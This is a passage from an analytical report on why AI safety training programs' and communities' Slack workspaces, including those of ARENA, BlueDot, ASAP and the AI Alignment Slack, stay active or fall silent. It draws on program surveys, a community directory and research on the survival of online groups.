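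ARENA's Slack workspace had over 300 members by the time Kathryn O'Rourke and McDougall wrote their report on the second bootcamp, which ended in June 2023. They also counted more than 2,800 unique visitors to the website with the exercises. That is about one Slack member for every nine visitors, which is quite high given that many visitors probably only looked around.

ARENA doesn't appear to have published a more recent membership figure or said how many people post. It advertised the workspace when recruiting for its third and fifth bootcamps, and was still doing so when it recruited for the seventh in autumn 2025. Each advertisement reaches hundreds of applicants. ARENA will reject most of them, and they may then want to study alone, so the workspace has a supply of possible newcomers that ASAP never had. But repeating a link takes almost no effort, so the advertisements are weak evidence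 of what people find when they join.

At least one learner looked for study partners elsewhere. *Starting AI Safety study group to do ARENA curriculum* recruited people for an online group through a form that asked about their availability, experience and preferred group size. The learner wrote that people could do the course alone, but a group would add accountability. ASAP had also offered accountability, but this group added a shared curriculum. The learner may have posted in ARENA's Slack as well, so this doesn't show that the workspace had failed.

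In its report on the sixth bootcamp, ARENA acknowledged that it had put most of its effort into teaching people in London and had simply made the materials available to everyone else. It planned to do more for independent learners and other organizations teaching the course by writing material for a broader audience and improving its website, but it didn't mention Slack in either plan. ARENA may think the workspace is fine as it is, but it was evidently not a priority.

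### What the in-person graduates report

ARENA has much better evidence about the people it teaches in London. After the second bootcamp, 13 of the 16 survey respondents strongly agreed that they had more valuable connections in the field, two agreed and one disagreed. ARENA reports that the benefit participants in the fourth bootcamp mentioned most often was meeting talented and like-minded people.

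Participants in the sixth bootcamp again named personal connections most often as their most valuable gain. Of the 26 who answered, 14 (54%) named connections, compared with 11 who named machine learning skills. ARENA's reported figure of 30% for connections is lower because it is a share of all the benefits mentioned, and most people mentioned more than one.

Much of this probably comes from the format. ARENA holds its bootcamps at the London Initiative for Safe AI, the shared office that MATS also uses, so participants have lunch with researchers from other organizations. They also spend hours programming together. One participant in the fourth bootcamp found this a much better way to get to know people than most social events. By the sixth, ARENA was using daily feedback to pair people who worked well together. A learner on Slack could arrange something similar over a video call, but would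 have to find a partner first.

ARENA's surveys for the fourth and sixth bootcamps ended on the last day, so they measure how many people made connections, not how many kept them. O'Rourke and McDougall planned to ask the second group of participants, after about six months, whether their network had been useful for jobs and projects. ARENA doesn't appear to have published the answers.

Some participants may have stayed in contact for longer. Several people from the second bootcamp kept working on their final projects long after it ended, though O'Rourke and McDougall didn't say whether they did so with their original teammates. Alumni of the fifth bootcamp who had found jobs in AI safety came back to give individual advice to participants in the sixth, but ARENA arranged these conversations, so they don't show that the alumni were still in touch with each other.

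After the fourth bootcamp, some participants wanted to continue their one-week projects. ARENA thought many of these could become publishable and proposed giving feedback, encouraging participants to write up their results and introducing them to collaborators. This support takes staff time, and a Slack channel would be only a small part of it.

### The workspace built around a library

McDougall also compared ASAP with the Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack, which still has a clear purpose. After leaving the AI company Anthropic, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda created TransformerLens because he was frustrated by how few public tools there were for studying what happens inside a language model. The library lets users record and change a model's internal activity while the model is running.

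TransformerLens's maintainers ask users to report bugs on GitHub and to use Slack for longer discussions, such as how to support an important new use or make a major contribution. They also invite people to share their projects on Slack. This division probably helps the workspace, because bugs are hard to track in Slack and a bug report is an awkward place to discuss the library's direction.

Other projects use the workspace too. Decode Research suggests asking there for help with importing files from other software into SAELens, a related library. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, invited readers to the workspace when it announced its research platform. In 2026, Neuronpedia's *Support & Contact* still recommended Slack for quick questions, in either the general channel or one named after the site.

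The library has also continued since its creator stopped maintaining it. Bryce Meyer led much of the work on its third version, and Jonah Larson took over as primary maintainer in February 2026. Larson announced that version on 17 April in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) and thanked many contributors. Each new release gives people something to ask about, but Larson asked for feedback through GitHub, a survey and individual calls, without mentioning Slack. People clearly still use the workspace to get help, but there are no public figures on how busy it is.

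McDougall's two comparisons also overlap. ARENA's interpretability exercises use TransformerLens, so someone stuck on an exercise could reasonably ask in either workspace. The comparisons are therefore closer to one example than two, and McDougall knew ARENA's workspace as the program's founder.

A third community, the Mech Interp Discord, shows that a shared subject isn't always enough to make a community active. It dates from 2023 and has over 3,000 members interested in the same research area as TransformerLens users. It has a reading group and has held hackathons, but its organizers, Victor and Burny, wrote in Manifund's *Mechanistic interpretability Discord events and research* that it had "never been very active" for the number of people reading it.

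*In-person AI safety communities* rates the same server as very active. Both descriptions could be accurate, since even 30 people posting every day would be only 1% of its members. The organizers also had a reason to emphasize the problem because they were asking for money to fix it.

Victor and Burny had been running the server in their free time. They wanted $18,000 to $40,000 to work on it part-time, or at least $100,000 for both of them to work full-time for a year. They planned more projects, hackathons and reading groups, which would give members something more specific to do together than share a general interest in interpretability. But they acknowledged that even with funding, people might not want to use the server.

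## Why some workspaces stay active and others fall silent

ASAP went quiet while BlueDot's workspace stayed busy, but the two differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why. *Communities*, Alignment Ecosystem Development's directory on AISafety.com, covers far more communities and sorts them into four categories, from inactive to very active. Alignment Ecosystem Development is a volunteer group that builds websites and other shared resources for the field.

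### What the directory shows

A preview copy of the listing, dated 30 March 2026, includes ten communities that use only Slack.

| Rating | Number | Workspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Very active | 5 | AI Alignment Slack, BlueDot Impact Community, EA Anywhere, EA Groups, Altruismo Eficaz y Racionalidad |
| Active | 2 | Beneficial AI Foundation, AI Safety Global Society |
| Semi-active | 2 | AI Safety for Lawyers, AGI Moratorium HQ |
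| Inactive | 1 | Alignment Ecosystem Slack |

Half of the workspaces are very active, but of the six that focus mainly on AI safety, only BlueDot's and the AI Alignment Slack are. EA Anywhere, EA Groups and Altruismo Eficaz y Racionalidad are mainly for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and AI safety is only one of their topics.

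Another 14 local groups use Slack as well as meeting in person, and none is rated inactive. This is only weak evidence that their workspaces are active, because the rating covers the whole group. A student club with a popular weekly meeting could be rated very active even if nobody had posted in its workspace for months.

The directory doesn't explain how much activity each rating requires. It began as an online document that volunteers maintained and anyone could add to. Readers of the post that announced it were encouraged to improve the descriptions of their own communities. If the ratings started the same way, some organizers may have rated their own groups.

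Somebody does revise the ratings. Two student networks, the Cambridge Long View Initiative and Positive Impact Society Erasmus, are rated inactive in the March copy but active in another, undated copy. Each of the ten Slack workspaces has the same rating in both copies.

The larger problem is that the directory is missing workspaces. BlueDot's is the only training program workspace it lists, with no entry for one from MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp or ARENA. This makes sense because the directory is for people looking for a community to join, and most of them couldn't join a closed workspace for MATS fellows. Adding ASAP, which is also missing, would double the number of inactive Slack workspaces in the directory.

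Inactive communities sometimes stay on the list. The March copy still includes Discord servers for two contests, AI Alignment Awards and Visible Thoughts, both marked inactive. Early on, one of the maintainers moved an inactive project to the bottom instead of deleting it. Of the 31 communities that use only Discord, seven (23%) are inactive, compared with one in ten for Slack. With so few Slack workspaces, the difference could easily be due to chance.

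### A workspace for the whole field

The AI Alignment Slack is the obvious place for graduates of any program to go. The directory describes it as the biggest real-time online community for AI safety, with channels for general topics, research fields and local groups. It has thousands of members, according to AISafety.com's home page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*.

The organization behind it, AI Safety Support, offered coaching and advice to people entering the field. It had received $425,000 from three funders by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, and shut down a year later. JJ Hepburn, who ran it, explained in the comments on *Shutting down AI Safety Support* that the money had run out during a long wait for a grant decision, and that Hepburn was also burned out.

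A reader who asked about the Slack workspace was told that it didn't need to close, that moderating it hadn't been much of a burden but could have been done better, and that it would be good if someone else took over. More than two and a half years after AI Safety Support closed, the directory still rated the workspace as very active. A large general workspace apparently needs much less upkeep than a training program does.

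The Alignment Ecosystem Slack is an invitation-only workspace for people working on the field's shared resources and on bringing in newcomers. Alignment Forum's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* asks anyone interested to message a user called plex with an overview of their involvement. This keeps the membership relevant, but every new member depends on one person reading a message and replying.

The quiet Slack's members may have moved elsewhere. Alignment Ecosystem Development has a Discord server for much the same people, and the directory rates it as active. The server has hosted monthly calls where people could pitch projects and find volunteers. If field-builders can get help there, they have little need for a second place to ask, and the Slack's silence may not be a great loss.

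Some workspaces are also accidentally hard to join. AGI Moratorium HQ, one of the two semi-active workspaces, is for people who want a global moratorium on artificial general intelligence. A reader of *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org* found that the invitation to the workspace worked only for people with an email address from a group in Maastricht. Somebody posted another link, but people who had the same problem and didn't comment may never have come back. ASAP's links also kept failing.

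A common workspace can replace some of what an alumni workspace does. A job advertisement reaches more people there, and someone with an unusual technical question is more likely to find an expert. It is less useful for keeping in touch with particular people. A former SPAR mentee who wants honest comments on a bad first draft would probably rather ask three old teammates than several thousand strangers. If the common workspace is on Slack's free plan, members also can't look up discussions from a year ago.

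A program's own workspace and a common one might also compete for people's time. *Identifying Competition and Mutualism Between Online Groups* (2021) cites earlier research which found that groups on Usenet, a discussion network older than the web, failed faster when their members also belonged to other groups, though studies in other settings had different results. BlueDot's workspace and the AI Alignment Slack are both very active, so a program's workspace can stay active alongside a common one. ASAP, where about 20 people voted on which app to use, had far fewer members to lose than BlueDot.

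### Studies of how online groups survive

Most online groups go silent soon after they are created. In *The Lifecycle and Cascade of WeChat Social Messaging Groups*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2015) started with the 2.3 million groups created on the Chinese messaging app WeChat on one day in July 2015. They removed groups with fewer than five messages and those containing spammers or inactive users, then followed the remaining 474,726 for up to 34 days. Almost 40% went silent within a week, and about 30% lasted longer than 30 days.

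The researchers randomly chose 60 long-lived and 40 short-lived groups and sorted them into types by name. All 16 family groups and all 13 groups of friends were long-lived. All eight travel groups and 13 of the 17 groups for events such as weddings were short-lived. Of the 16 class groups, the closest equivalent to a training program, 12 were long-lived.

That makes 75% of class groups long-lived, but the sample overrepresented long-lived groups, which made up 60% of it and only about 30% of the full data. Correcting for this lowers the share to about 60%, which is a rough estimate because there were only 16 class groups. More importantly, the class may still have been running after 30 days. By the same standard, the channel for a six-week BlueDot course would count as long-lived before the course had finished.

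The broader pattern probably applies to AI safety programs. People who know each other well have reasons to keep talking that don't depend on a particular event. MATS fellows who live and work together for ten weeks are more likely to become friends than eight people who spend 12 hours discussing readings on Zoom.

An experiment gives better evidence about what keeps people posting. For *Commit*, Popowski, Zhang and Bernstein (2024) built a group chat app in which members couldn't read the discussion until they had promised to contribute. Members had to renew the promise every couple of days to stay in the group. The app reminded them of it, but didn't punish those who broke it or tell the rest of the group.

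The researchers randomly assigned groups totaling 57 participants to this app or to a version that required no promise. Both versions sent the same number of notifications, and the version without promises used standard techniques to encourage contributions. In the third week, 87% of participants in the groups with promises were still active, compared with 19% in the others. The median participant in the groups with promises also sent twice as many messages. In interviews, people said that starting a conversation felt less risky when everyone had promised to take part.

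The difference is very large, and because assignment was random, it is unlikely to come from keener people choosing to make promises. But members of the same chat influence each other, so the 57 participants provide far fewer than 57 independent tests. The study also lasted three weeks, which is shorter than most of the programs in this report. The result applies best to a course in progress, where a facilitator could ask everyone to promise one post before the next session.

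Requiring members to promise regular posts would be harder with alumni. Few people with a full-time job would promise to post every two days, and shutting out those who don't would exclude graduates who only want to read job advertisements. A promise to post once a quarter might be more realistic, though the experiment can't show whether it would work. The experiment does make it more plausible that ASAP declined because it asked for an update every two weeks but let people who never posted go on reading.

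Raban, Moldovan and Jones (2010), in *An empirical study of critical mass and online community survival*, examined 282 new chat channels and found that their lifespan was related to the number of early messages and the variety of users. The researchers followed the channels, which had all started in the same month, for six months, according to ISRAEL21c's news report *Want a thriving online community?*. Turnover was the best predictor of survival, and channels lasted longer when more of their members changed.

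The link between newcomers and channel activity was a correlation, and newcomers may join channels because they are already active. Even so, it gives reason to doubt that an active channel is a sign that its original members have stayed.

*Are All Successful Communities Alike?* (2019), a much larger study, also distinguishes between how long a group lasts and whether its members stay. It compared tens of thousands of Reddit groups using four measures of success. Groups that did well on one measure tended to do well on the others, but the measures had different predictors. How unequally members shared the writing was a good predictor of both growth and whether members stayed, while the style of language was the best predictor of how long the group lasted. The distinction applies to a program's Slack too, but the predictors may not, because Reddit groups are mostly open to strangers and have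 no graduation date.

### How a workspace can refill

Suppose a course adds 200 people to its Slack every three months and never removes anyone. Half of each cohort post at least once during their first quarter, when the course is running. In the following quarters the share falls to 10%, 4% and 2%, and then stays at 1%. These figures are invented. After two years, the workspace looks like this:

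| When members joined | Members | People who posted this quarter |
|---|---|---|
| This quarter | 200 | 100 |
| Last quarter | 200 | 20 |
| Two quarters ago | 200 | 8 |
| Three quarters ago | 200 | 4 |
| A year ago or more | 800 | 8 |
| Total | 1,600 | 140 |

Of the 140 people who posted in the workspace this quarter, 100 are current participants. Only 8 of the 800 people who joined at least a year ago posted. The total will stay at about 140 a quarter for as long as the course keeps recruiting, so the workspace could well be rated very active even though almost none of its older members post.

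If the course stopped recruiting, the number of people posting would fall from 140 to 42 in the next quarter and 24 in the one after. The community would appear to have collapsed suddenly, although the earlier cohorts had mostly stopped posting long before.

A second workspace belongs to a single camp of 200 people, 30 of whom still post a year after the camp. That is less than a quarter as many people as post in the course's workspace, but it is 15% of the camp's alumni, compared with 1% for the course.

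Like the first example, BlueDot's workspace has a steady supply of newcomers, but BlueDot hasn't published activity by cohort, so it's unclear whether the two are otherwise similar. Administrators on a paid plan could find out by matching each member's activity, including reading, to the date they took the course.

### Comparing the cases

The table below compares the programs and workspaces on the features that might explain their survival. The last column mixes different kinds of evidence, so readers can't use it to rank them.

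| Case | New members | Shared task | Paid staff | In-person contact | Follow-on funding | Evidence of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | Monthly | Course | Yes | Occasional | Grants for some | Very active in the directory |
| AI Safety Camp | Yearly | Team project | Few, sometimes unpaid | Rare since 2020 | Grants for 9 of the first 74 teams | Some teams continued; median of five contacts in a small survey |
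| SPAR | Usually twice a year | Team project | Yes | Mostly remote | No regular scheme known | Program calls continuing "common," without a figure |
| MATS | Three times a year | Research with a mentor | Yes | Daily for most | Paid extension for most | 63% of surveyed alumni had met a collaborator; some find the Slack useful |
| ARENA's study workspace | Irregular | Coding exercises | Yes, mainly for the bootcamp | Little for most | None known | Over 300 members in 2023; nothing more recent |
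| ASAP | Few after launch, as far as is known | None | None known | None planned | None | Founder called it "no longer very active" |
| AI Alignment Slack | Open to anyone | None | None known since 2023 | Channels for local groups | None | Very active in the directory |
| Alignment Ecosystem Slack | By invitation | General field-building | None known | None known | None known | Inactive in the directory |

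A steady supply of newcomers is the explanation that best fits the evidence on channel activity. The two very active workspaces, the AI Alignment Slack and BlueDot's, both get a steady supply, while ASAP and the Alignment Ecosystem Slack were harder to find or join. It is unclear whether newcomers keep the AI Alignment Slack active or its activity attracts them, since people recommend a workspace partly because it is busy. The cause is clearer for BlueDot, which enrolls new participants every month regardless of how active its Slack is.

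SPAR's planned summer break in 2026 offers a simple test of whether newcomers or alumni keep a workspace active. Posting in SPAR's Slack should have dropped over the summer and recovered with the new cohort if newcomers sustain it, but dropped only a little if alumni do. Kairos could check this in Slack's statistics.

McDougall considered a shared task the main thing ASAP lacked, but a workspace can stay active without one. The AI Alignment Slack has no common task and is still busy, probably because of its size. If 1% of 3,000 members care about a narrow topic, 30 people can keep a channel going, but 1% of a group of 20 is less than one person. Small workspaces therefore need a common focus much more than large ones.

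A common cause may not be enough to keep a workspace active. Members of the Alignment Ecosystem Slack all worked on building the field, but one might have been organizing a student group while another was making a website, so they were in much the same position as ASAP's members.

Paid staff don't seem essential for keeping channels active, given that the AI Alignment Slack outlived the organization that ran it. At BlueDot, staff may contribute most to the workspace by running the courses that bring people in. Staff matter more for small groups and individuals, because somebody has to notice when a team is struggling or introduce two people who should meet.

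In-person contact and follow-on funding have more to do with whether teams and relationships last. MATS has the most of both and the best survey evidence of lasting relationships, but it also selects its fellows carefully, employs research managers and gives everyone a mentor, so comparing programs can't separate the effects of these factors. Even a perfect alumni survey from every program would have trouble doing so, because MATS fellows were already more likely than most BlueDot participants to become full-time researchers.

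Teams can also last without first spending months in the same office. AI Standards Lab grew out of an online camp, though it had grants to keep it going.
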